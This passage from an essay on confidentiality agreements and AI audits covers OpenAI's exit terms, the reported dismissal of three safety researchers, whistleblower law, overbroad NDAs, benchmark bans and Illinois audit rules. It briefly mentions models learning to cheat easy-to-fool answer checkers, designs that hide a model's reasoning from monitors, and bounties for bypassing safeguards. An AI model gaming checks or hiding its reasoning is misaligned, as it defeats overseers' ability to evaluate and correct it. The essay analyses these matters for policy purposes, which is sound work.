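Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses both limit what an auditor can learn from former employees, who are among the few people able to read a published audit and notice that the auditor asked the wrong questions. Under a non-disparagement clause, they could not point this out if it reflected badly on the developer, even if they referred only to the published report. They could still call the audit inadequate under a confidentiality clause, but perhaps not explain why. A broad definition of confidential information narrows this difference, because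 almost any specific criticism of a company draws on something the critic learned there.

### The complaint to the SEC and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI's agreements may also have been illegal. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful reports. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

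Members of Congress took up the complaint. On 22 July, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, the Whistleblowers Blog reports. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for records of changes to the NDAs, of employees' requests to disclose information and of any SEC investigation, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The complaint is an allegation, not a finding, but that matters less than usual here because OpenAI had by then withdrawn the terms that outsiders found most objectionable.

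Some insiders wanted more than the withdrawal of those terms. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that in June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

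The letter, which VentureBeat published in full, asked AI companies for four commitments. The companies would not prohibit criticism about risks, or hold back vested pay to punish it. They would give staff an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism, provided employees protected trade secrets. They would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

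The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because even its most worried employee could decide that the other routes had failed and publish its secrets. The request for an independent organisation is more modest and much more relevant to audits. An organisation with the necessary expertise, bound by an NDA and able to hear from employees without exposing them, would be close to an embedded auditor. The signatories asked for a protected way to reach such an organisation more than two years before OpenAI announced its pilots.

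### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI's first statement accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). Early reports described the alleged recipient of the information only as an outside AI safety organisation.

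All three worked on problems that outside auditors also study. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people or software can detect a model's intentions by reading its chain of thought. Both were involved in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research. Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a later, fuller account by The Wall Street Journal. In September a news article described the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them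 of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) states that Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time. OpenAI reportedly found that the chats with him were set to delete messages automatically. Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators for METR's August review, so OpenAI had authorised at least some contact between its staff and Redwood.

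On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of the September article and said they did not know who was. They said they had no motive, because the article had undermined their effort to get several companies to limit designs that hide a model's reasoning. They also believed that their dealings with outsiders had never gone beyond what their jobs required.

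The dismissed employees each had a separate explanation. Korbak said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its policies while the work went on. He said he had tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time, and that building trust with the investigators required close communication. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

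Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, which required talking to them. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case was about a sensitive email that she opened by accident. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's inbox so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her email program continued to mix the executive's messages with her own. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening the email and asked IT again to remove her access.

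OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day. Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, that there had been a "breach of trust", and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. The company also shared an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three researchers' work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But the company did not directly answer questions from the news site TechCrunch about which policies the three had violated.

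On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, though a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not compel a company to answer.

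### What the two sides disagree about

OpenAI and the researchers agree that Korbak communicated with METR, Balesni shared documents with outsiders, and Wang opened an executive's email. They disagree about whether any of this broke OpenAI's rules and whether confidential information reached anyone who should not have had it. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. OpenAI has not published evidence that they did, and no outside body has reported checking either account.

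The deleted messages don't settle the question, since someone leaking a model design would want messages to disappear, but so would many people who value their privacy. A preference for Signal is not suspicious in itself, because the NDA for FrontierMath's hardest problems required contributors to use it. However, automatic deletion may leave both OpenAI and the researchers unable to prove what was or wasn't sent. Using it was probably unwise for employees who handled such sensitive material, whatever they discussed.

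Balesni and OpenAI could both be sincere. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and OpenAI says its staff mishandled sensitive information. Perhaps he removed everything he considered sensitive, but the company's definition was broader. Suppose an employee tells an outsider that a new design "makes the reasoning harder to read" but doesn't explain how the design works. A safety researcher might see this as a warning that leaves out the trade secret. A manager might reply that the design's existence was the secret, because a rival would learn that the approach was worth trying. OpenAI has had a similar dispute before. Free Press Journal reports that the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

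OpenAI's motive is also in dispute. Balesni wrote that the company had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three had posted on social media in September in favour of slowing AI development or about safety concerns. However, according to the open letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", so OpenAI could have dismissed hundreds of others for that opinion. This is some evidence for OpenAI's account, but it isn't conclusive, because Wang coined the term "pacing", and dismissing three prominent people can frighten the rest without the company having to dismiss them all.

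OpenAI had good reasons to worry about leaks. Its model designs are worth a great deal to competitors, and police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room that executives used. But the researchers say they received very different explanations (conversations with METR in one case, an email in another), so other employees can learn very little from the phrase "pattern of misconduct" about what to avoid.

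### Why unclear limits discourage cooperation

An employee who talks to an auditor takes a personal risk for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. If a remark helps METR find a dangerous fault, the public and the company are safer, but the employee may get no credit. If the company decides the remark revealed too much, the employee may lose a very well-paid job. A careful employee can say everything the company allows only if the limits are clear. Otherwise, the employee has to stay well short of them, and auditors miss remarks that the company would gladly have allowed.

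An auditor might not hear a remark like the one to METR's team about training agents to collaborate, because it revealed a detail of OpenAI's training and fell outside the agreed scope. An employee who had just watched security guards escort METR's technical contact from the building might well have left it out, and METR would not have known that anything was missing.

Korbak et al. wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak. They know these people well, but they also have an interest in portraying their own dismissal as harmful. Fear is also difficult for outsiders to measure, because an employee who decides not to mention something leaves no record of the decision.

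OpenAI's reply is, in effect, that employees have authorised ways to raise concerns and work with outsiders, so they need not choose between safety and secrecy. This argument has considerable merit. If a conversation goes through an authorised channel, the company knows what it has revealed and can check that the listener has signed an NDA. An individual employee may also fail to recognise another team's trade secret.

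Such channels protect safety only if employees know where to find them and if concerns sent through them have some effect. According to the open letter, the rules were still being written when Korbak had to follow them, which casts doubt on the first condition. On the second, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees used the proper channel and it failed. An outside auditor is most useful in that situation because it can judge a warning without a launch date to meet.

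The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or to give auditors less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was one of the four assessors it announced in November. Under the November terms, employees need OpenAI's approval to talk to Apollo. This rule is clearer than what they had before, but it is so strict that it may discourage them as much as a vague one. Nothing public shows that the dismissals caused these terms, and OpenAI might have wanted them anyway.

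### Laws that override an NDA

US law protects some disclosures no matter what an employee or auditor has signed, but lawmakers wrote these protections mainly for people who report to the government rather than to an auditor.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, but it also gives whistleblowers immunity. No individual, including a member of an auditor's staff, can be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers secrets in court documents filed under seal. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that doesn't can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from that person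 under the act.

This immunity blocks claims under trade secret law but doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract. Someone under a broad NDA who reported a safety result that was confidential only under that contract would have to rely on another law or persuade a court that enforcing the contract would be against public policy. The act also doesn't stop an employer from dismissing the person who made the report.

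The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede an individual from communicating with the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The complaint of July 2024 relied on this kind of protection. The rule is not limited to employees or to listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over its exit agreements, and in 2024 it fined a part of JPMorgan over agreements with clients. A METR researcher could therefore use the rule too, but only to report securities violations. An auditor who found that a developer had lied to investors about its safety tests could probably report that to the SEC despite an NDA, but could not rely on the rule to report a dangerous model about which the company had told no lies.

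California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the only one of these laws written for AI developers. It prohibits them from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who report. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

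SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes many people on a safety team, but not auditors, contractors, or engineers elsewhere in the company who notice something wrong. The threshold is also high, so an employee who learned that someone had switched off a monitor for a weekend might find it hard to show that this created a danger of that size.

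Grassley and several colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. The legislation would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It would cover reports to federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people with authority inside the company. No contract could waive these rights. Neither chamber had passed the bill by the end of 2025. In October 2026 the House Democrats were still asking Altman for a voluntary promise, which suggests that employees had no such federal protection.

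| Law | Whom it protects | Does it cover an outside auditor's staff? | Which authorities may they tell? | Does it cover telling an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | Any individual | Yes | Federal, state and local officials | No |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Yes | The SEC | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | No | California's attorney general and federal authorities | No |
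| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors | Contractors, but less clearly the staff of an unpaid nonprofit | Federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress | No |

The last column has one possible exception. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reach an official "directly or indirectly", so an employee could argue that an auditor was only passing on the report. At best, this argument would cover suspected violations of law, but most conversations with auditors are about whether a test was any good or what happened during training.

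The laws would therefore have done little for Korbak if OpenAI did dismiss him for the way he talked to METR. They would have protected him if he had taken a sufficiently serious concern to California's attorney general, but not if he had explained the same concern to the investigators OpenAI had invited in. In most US jobs, including those in California, an employer can also dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the actual reason isn't one the law forbids. An employee who suspects retaliation may have to sue just to find out what the reason was.

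A developer could close much of this gap by promising its staff, in a written contract, that it will not punish them for anything they tell a named auditor about listed subjects, such as failed tests, gaps in monitoring or the training of a particular model. The auditor has already signed an NDA, so the information would not become public without the agreed review. The risk that an auditor passes a secret to a rival would rise somewhat, and a resentful employee might reveal more than the auditor needed to know. The developer could limit both risks by choosing the subjects carefully. Employees would also need the right to enforce the promise themselves, since an auditor that hopes to be invited back may not want to sue on their behalf.

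## Confidentiality clauses that restrict job changes, rivals and customers

OpenAI's exit agreements limited what former employees could say about the company. Confidentiality clauses can also limit where people work, because most forbid workers to use confidential information as well as to reveal it. A clause that covers nearly everything a worker learned has much the same effect as a non-compete, which keeps the worker from joining a rival. In 2020 a California appeal court struck down such a clause in a dispute between the securities trader Richard Brown and his former employer.

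### A trader who could not use what he knew

In 2005 Brown joined TGS Management, which practised statistical arbitrage, a highly computerised form of share trading. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Quant Firm Employee’s Noncompete Suit Revived in California* (2020), his contract barred him from directly competitive work for two years after he left. Its confidentiality provisions had no end date.

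Hrdy and Seaman report in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024) that those provisions defined confidential information as anything "used or usable in" TGS's business, or "about or relating to" it. The business included analysing and trading securities, so the definition covered most of what a trader might know.

TGS dismissed Brown without cause in 2016, when it still owed him two deferred bonuses. He asked a court to declare that he could compete with TGS without losing them. Seyfarth Shaw's *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020) reports that Brown attached a draft of his separation agreement to a court filing, and that TGS said the draft revealed its clients' identities and its bonus formula. An arbitrator decided that Brown had broken the confidentiality provisions and forfeited both bonuses, and ordered him to pay about $2.6 million towards TGS's legal fees and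 costs. A trial court confirmed the award.

The appeal court reversed it under Section 16600, a California statute that voids contracts restraining anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. TGS argued that its definition excluded information generally known in the securities industry. The judges replied that statistical arbitrage makes money only if its methods are not generally known, so a trader limited to common knowledge could not do the job profitably. The contract also excluded what Brown had known before he joined, but only if he had written records to prove it, and the judges agreed with him that this requirement was absurd.

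The court held that the provisions were void from the start and that TGS could not use them to take Brown's bonuses. But TGS could still try to show that he had forfeited the money through fraud or deliberate deception.

The arbitrator declined to decide whether the provisions were legal because nobody could foresee what Brown's next job would involve. The appeal court held that he was entitled to a ruling on the wording alone. Otherwise, he would have had to take a job and wait for TGS to sue him to find out whether he was allowed to do it.

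The court's point about common knowledge applies equally to AI. A training method gives a developer an advantage only while rivals don't know it, so an exclusion for public information leaves a specialist with little to offer that anyone would pay for.

### How common such clauses are

Law professors Hrdy and Seaman wanted to know whether Brown's contract was unusual. They collected 446 confidentiality agreements that had become public in federal trade secret lawsuits filed in the year starting May 2016. Most were between employers and employees, and a few were with independent contractors.

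| Feature of the agreement | Share of the 446 |
|---|---|
| Covers "confidential" information | 97% |
| Expressly covers trade secrets | 77% |
| Forbids unauthorised use as well as disclosure | 88% |
| Sets no time limit | 93% |
| Excludes no category of information | 40% |
| Excludes the worker's general knowledge, skill and experience | 4% |
| Lets the employer seek a court order to stop a breach | 79% |
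| Lets the employer recover its legal fees | 48% |

A confidentiality clause does the most harm when it bans the use of information as well as its disclosure, extends to general skill, never expires and is enforced by a court order. Even workers who can keep a secret can't easily stop using knowledge that has become part of how they think. They may have to leave the field indefinitely, whereas an ordinary non-compete would end after a year or two.

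Hrdy and Seaman describe a 1975 case in which a company called Structural Dynamics sued former employees. The court found that they had taken no trade secrets, only skill and knowledge from their old jobs, and it refused to enforce their non-competes. But it still enforced their confidentiality agreements, with an injunction and a royalty covering three years.

Hrdy and Seaman acknowledge that agreements that never reach court could be milder than those in the sample, because employers that write the broadest clauses may also be the quickest to sue. The percentages are therefore better evidence that employers use very broad clauses than of how many workers have signed one.

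### A test for clauses that go beyond trade secrets

US courts usually enforce confidentiality agreements unless the worker can show a problem. Hrdy and Seaman would reverse this for any agreement that covers more than trade secrets. The employer would have to prove three things:

- The information is legitimately secret, meaning that it is neither public nor generally known in the industry.
- The clause does not stop the worker from using general knowledge, skill and experience in a new job.
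- The information is still secret when the worker wants to use or reveal it.

The last requirement replaces a fixed time limit. Hrdy and Seaman accept that a secret can deserve protection for decades, but they see no reason to enforce secrecy once the information is public.

They do not want to limit employers to protecting trade secrets, and their reasons are fairly persuasive. Suppose a company spends heavily on a dataset and sells access to it under strict conditions, and then outsiders find a cheap, legal way to reconstruct it. The dataset may stop being a trade secret, but an employee who took a copy did none of the work of reconstructing it. Companies also have good reason to keep some information private, such as medical records, even though it gives them no advantage over competitors. In these cases a contract can protect the information without keeping anyone out of a profession.

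The same reasoning would let a company protect facts that merely embarrass it. Hrdy and Seaman say that other laws, or a judge's view of public policy, might still override such a clause, but their test would not. Their test would help an auditor who wants to change clients much more than it would help one who wants to publish a bad safety score.

### Courts and legislatures since Brown

In 2022 a California trial court applied *Brown* to Google's employment agreement, which defined confidential information as anything relating to the company or its business that was not generally known. Google pointed out that nothing in the agreement expressly stopped employees from using their skills elsewhere or describing them to a new employer. The court found that the definition did so implicitly and ruled the clause an illegal non-compete. Google's wording is close to OpenAI's 2025 definition for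 outside assessors, which covered any information or knowledge "regarding OpenAI and its business". However, the excerpts from OpenAI's terms had more exclusions, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

Littler, a law firm that represents employers, criticizes *Brown*. It cites California decisions from 1987 and 2008 that let companies protect proprietary information, and writes that the recent cases "muddy the waters". Even under *Brown*, a clause that covers only real secrets should be enforceable.

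Other states have moved in a similar direction. Colorado's 2022 law permits reasonable confidentiality provisions, but not ones that stop workers from disclosing their general training, knowledge, skill or experience. Since January 2024, California has made it unlawful to put a void non-compete in an employment contract, and has let workers sue over one regardless of where they signed it. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a national rule banning most non-competes, and Rutgers noted that the commission had cited Hrdy and Seaman's article. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

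### An auditor who moves between developers

Suppose an auditor works as an independent contractor at a developer, Alder. She learns that Alder trains its models on short programming tasks and moves to longer ones only when a model solves 60% of the short ones. This schedule has cut Alder's training costs by a third. She also sees that models learn to cheat when the program that checks their answers is easy to fool. Six months later a rival, Birch, hires her to audit its training.

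Alder could easily justify keeping the 60% schedule secret under Hrdy and Seaman's test, because it is specific, valuable and unknown outside the company. Trade secret law would probably bar the auditor from revealing it to Birch even if she had never signed a contract. Alder could not as easily justify restricting her habit of inspecting the checking program first, because an experienced auditor could have picked it up in many places and it is part of the skill that Birch is paying for.

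The case is harder if Birch's models cheat because they move to long tasks too early. She can report that cheating rises with task length, since Birch's own records show it, but she can't recommend Alder's threshold. She may have thought of comparing short and long tasks only because she had seen Alder's schedule, and a clause that forbids all use would arguably cover even that comparison. The test seems to favour letting her make it, because the comparison reveals nothing about Alder, though a judge might disagree if the idea was very unusual. If Alder later publishes its schedule, she could use it freely under the test, even if her contract says the duty lasts forever.

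An auditor's position is weaker if she works for an audit organisation that signed the NDA. Hrdy and Seaman exclude contracts between businesses from their proposal, reasoning that both sides usually have lawyers and similar bargaining power. That poorly describes a small nonprofit negotiating with a leading AI company. California's Supreme Court also treats such contracts more leniently. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), it held that courts should judge a restraint between businesses by its effect on competition rather than void it automatically. But the organisation will normally have to bind its staff to the same terms, and an auditor could try to challenge her own agreement.

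Much of this uncertainty depends on how the contract identifies the secrets. If Alder lists forty documents and the schedule is in one of them, the auditor knows what she can't repeat, and a court can check. But auditors also learn from conversations and screens, which the list doesn't cover. Alder can confirm in writing, within a couple of weeks, which spoken remarks it considers confidential. A clause covering all knowledge gained in the audit saves Alder that work, but the auditor then has to guess which of her ideas Alder could claim, and a cautious one might turn down Birch.

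IPWatchdog's *The New Challenge to Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2023) explains that a non-compete, which bans work for rivals, spares employers messy litigation over whether someone broke a confidentiality agreement, but calls it "a blunt instrument" because it also prevents fair competition. The case for a non-compete is strongest where a leak would be almost impossible to prove. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order temporarily barring a former PepsiCo employee from a job at Quaker, its direct competitor in sports drinks, because he would inevitably have drawn on PepsiCo's current plans.

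A limit on an auditor's next job seems justified when she has learned a specific secret that is still valuable and the new work would make it very hard not to use it. That would cover designing Birch's training schedule, but probably not auditing Birch's safeguards against cyberattacks. The limit should also be short and apply only to her, such as a cooling-off period or a rule against working for both companies at once. A ban on her whole organisation could help Alder commercially, because a rival that can't hire a competent auditor will find it harder to convince customers that its models are safe.

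### Terms that stop customers publishing test results

Contracts can also require silence from customers who never see a trade secret. Software licences have long forbidden buyers to publish benchmark results without the seller's permission. People in the database industry call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow.

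New York challenged a similar restriction that Network Associates, the seller of McAfee antivirus software, placed on its customers. The company printed a notice on its disks and download page barring customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without its consent. In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion compared six firewalls, including the company's Gauntlet. The magazine apparently asked for permission to review Gauntlet, was refused, and published anyway. Gauntlet did badly, and Network Associates complained, quoting the notice.

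The state's attorney general sued, and in January 2003 the court found the notice deceptive, according to the decision reproduced in FindLaw's *People v. Network Associates*. The notice called its restrictions "rules and regulations", but they did not appear in the licence agreement, which was presented as the complete contract. A customer who read both might conclude that some law prohibited bad reviews. The judge banned the notice and ordered the company to tell the attorney general thirty days before restricting the publication of tests again. She also ordered it to count the copies it had sold with the notice, so that the court could consider the state's request for a penalty of 50 cents a copy.

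The ruling did not outlaw benchmark bans in general. A company that stated the same restriction plainly in its licence would avoid the deception the judge identified. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) described the decision as novel and as a warning to vendors.

Network Associates had one fair concern, that a test of an old version could mislead buyers of the new one. AI developers can raise the same concern because they update their models often. But Network Associates addressed it without a ban in its own replacement wording, which asked testers to check with the company first that they had the current version. A reviewer can also just state the version and the date.

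Congress later gave some reviewers firmer protection through the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, including assessments of a product's performance. The act could protect someone who pays for a chatbot and posts its test scores, but not an auditor with a negotiated NDA, because it covers only terms that a company imposes without a meaningful chance to negotiate. It also leaves companies free to protect trade secrets.

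### Terms that stop customers building rival models

The terms of leading AI services restrict competition more directly. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms bar customers from using its service to build a competing product or train competing models, and Google's terms for developers who use Gemini contain a similar ban.

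The main justification is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a model and a rival buys two million answers from it for $50,000. By training on them, the rival may get a fair part of the model's ability. Trade secret law generally allows people to learn from a product they have bought, so the developer relies on the contract. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models.

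The bans can also affect people who aren't copying anything. A general-purpose model has so many uses that almost any AI product competes with it in at least one. OpenAI's terms for businesses make an exception for models that sort or classify data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. So an audit firm could use ChatGPT's answers to train a lie detector for its own use, but might breach the terms by selling it to other auditors. A ban limited to training general-purpose models on large numbers of outputs would cover distillation without restricting the lie detector.

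A ban on competing use is also hard to reconcile with independent research. Academics who publish a dataset of a model's mistakes can't control who trains on it. If a rival trains on it, the academics may have helped that rival compete, even though their purpose was to show where the model fails.

### Protection for testers who act in good faith

Terms of service also hinder outsiders who test models for safety. To find out whether a chatbot will help write malicious software, a tester has to ask it to, which the terms usually forbid. The developer can then close the tester's account or threaten to sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), argued that this discourages useful research and proposed two kinds of protection.

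Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. Both matter because a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit still can't finish a study without access to the model. A university or another independent body could vet the researchers instead of the developer, or researchers could appeal if the developer closed their accounts.

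Developers can reasonably object that a criminal would also claim to be doing research, and that criminals and researchers may send identical requests. Vetting helps, though it could exclude amateurs who are good at finding faults. The reporting rules also help, since someone who privately tells the developer about a flaw and allows time to fix it is not behaving like a criminal.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes at each developer to receive the reports, and a shared centre to pass them on to everyone affected. The centre would be useful because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. But an assessor under OpenAI's 2025 terms could not have shared such a discovery without permission, because the terms forbade using confidential information except in work for OpenAI.

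Developers have accepted parts of this. According to the 2024 paper, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover some model safety research. In 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who found a general way around its safeguards. Such bounties pay for faults the company has asked about, so a researcher who wants to show that a model gives worse medical advice to women may not qualify. The promises are also voluntary, and the developer usually judges whether a tester acted in good faith.

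Researchers have also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the law against bypassing digital locks, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harms. The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, largely because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over accounts rather than from copyright law. An exemption would not have stopped a developer from enforcing its terms of service or closing a tester's account.

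## Laws and the White House accord that call for outside audits

METR, Apollo and Transluce could examine OpenAI only because OpenAI allowed it. Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to have a yearly outside audit, and in September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors. A developer that must be audited can't refuse every auditor, but it can still require the one it hires to sign an NDA, which the Illinois law expressly allows.

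### Whom Illinois requires to hire an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its outside audit requirement applies only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets both conditions, whichever is later.

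The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the audit provisions don't stop the developer from hiring a different auditor the year after a harsh report.

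The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its models are safe. The developer has to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Suppose the framework promises that specialists will spend two days testing each new model for help with biological weapons. The auditor can find out whether they did, but even if two days is far too short, the developer may still have complied, because it set the test itself. The auditor does have to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which leaves some room for criticism.

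The same part of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor should check those statements too. METR made a similar check when it compared Anthropic's public claims about the speed of its research with its private ones, but METR needed Anthropic's agreement to do so. Illinois gives auditors a right to the unredacted version of everything a developer publishes under the law.

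### What the auditor may see and write down

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. That is a better starting point than a contract that lets the developer decide each request, but the wording doesn't mention staff interviews or tests on the model. An auditor who wants either would have to argue that "materials" covers it or negotiate for it in the contract.

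The developer may then impose security rules to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Examples in the Illinois law include confidentiality requirements, review on the developer's premises, and restrictions on taking notes or copying, keeping or removing materials. Several of these resemble the conditions that Cybergenetics wanted for the expert reviewing TrueAllele's code. New Jersey's judges doubted that handwritten notes were practical for reviewing software, and the Illinois law lets a developer restrict even those.

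Legislators wrote these provisions partly in response to the industry. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others about auditors' qualifications, what the audit covers and the protection of proprietary information. Companies have good reason to want that protection, since they will have to show outside auditors confidential information every year. But the law doesn't ban any specific contract terms, so a developer could still propose automatic damages or a right to reject individual auditors.

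An auditor forbidden to take any notes can reasonably object that the ban seems to conflict with the developer's duty to provide the access an audit needs. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, explain any serious departure from the law and assess the developer's controls, which nobody can do reliably from memory. But only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and an auditor who complains may lose a client long before a court rules.

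### Who reads the full audit report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. This list omits "confidential business information", which is one of the grounds for restricting the auditor. The developer can therefore require the auditor to keep an embarrassing test score confidential, but it can't redact the score from the published copy unless one of the permitted grounds applies. OpenAI's 2025 terms for assessors would have let the company withhold such a score simply by refusing approval.

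The developer must also describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret. The developer alone decides what to redact, and the law gives the auditor no right to comment on those decisions.

State officials cannot check them either. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the attorney general and the state's emergency agency receive the redacted report, while the developer keeps the full one. If officials ask for access to the full report, the developer can still redact it on the same grounds. The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if officials hold them. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these documents, perhaps through a lawsuit, but gave officials no automatic right to a copy.

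Suppose an auditor finds that a developer skipped a promised security test on three of its twelve models. The developer redacts the paragraph reporting this and describes it as "details of cybersecurity testing". The test's design may well need protection, but the fact that the developer skipped it probably doesn't. The attorney general sees only the redacted version, like everyone else, and has no particular reason to investigate. The auditor knows what the paragraph said but may have promised not to disclose it.

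A developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developers the law covers all have revenues above $500 million, while Cybergenetics wanted $1 million from any expert who broke its NDA.

### An auditor who wants to warn a regulator

Like California's SB 53, the Illinois law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers. It doesn't specify whose employees it covers, but it requires developers to notify all of them of these rights, by posting a notice at work or writing to them every year, which suggests that it covers the developer's own employees. An auditor's staff probably can't rely on this protection. They could report a critical safety incident through the channel open to the public, but the law doesn't state that such a report overrides an NDA.

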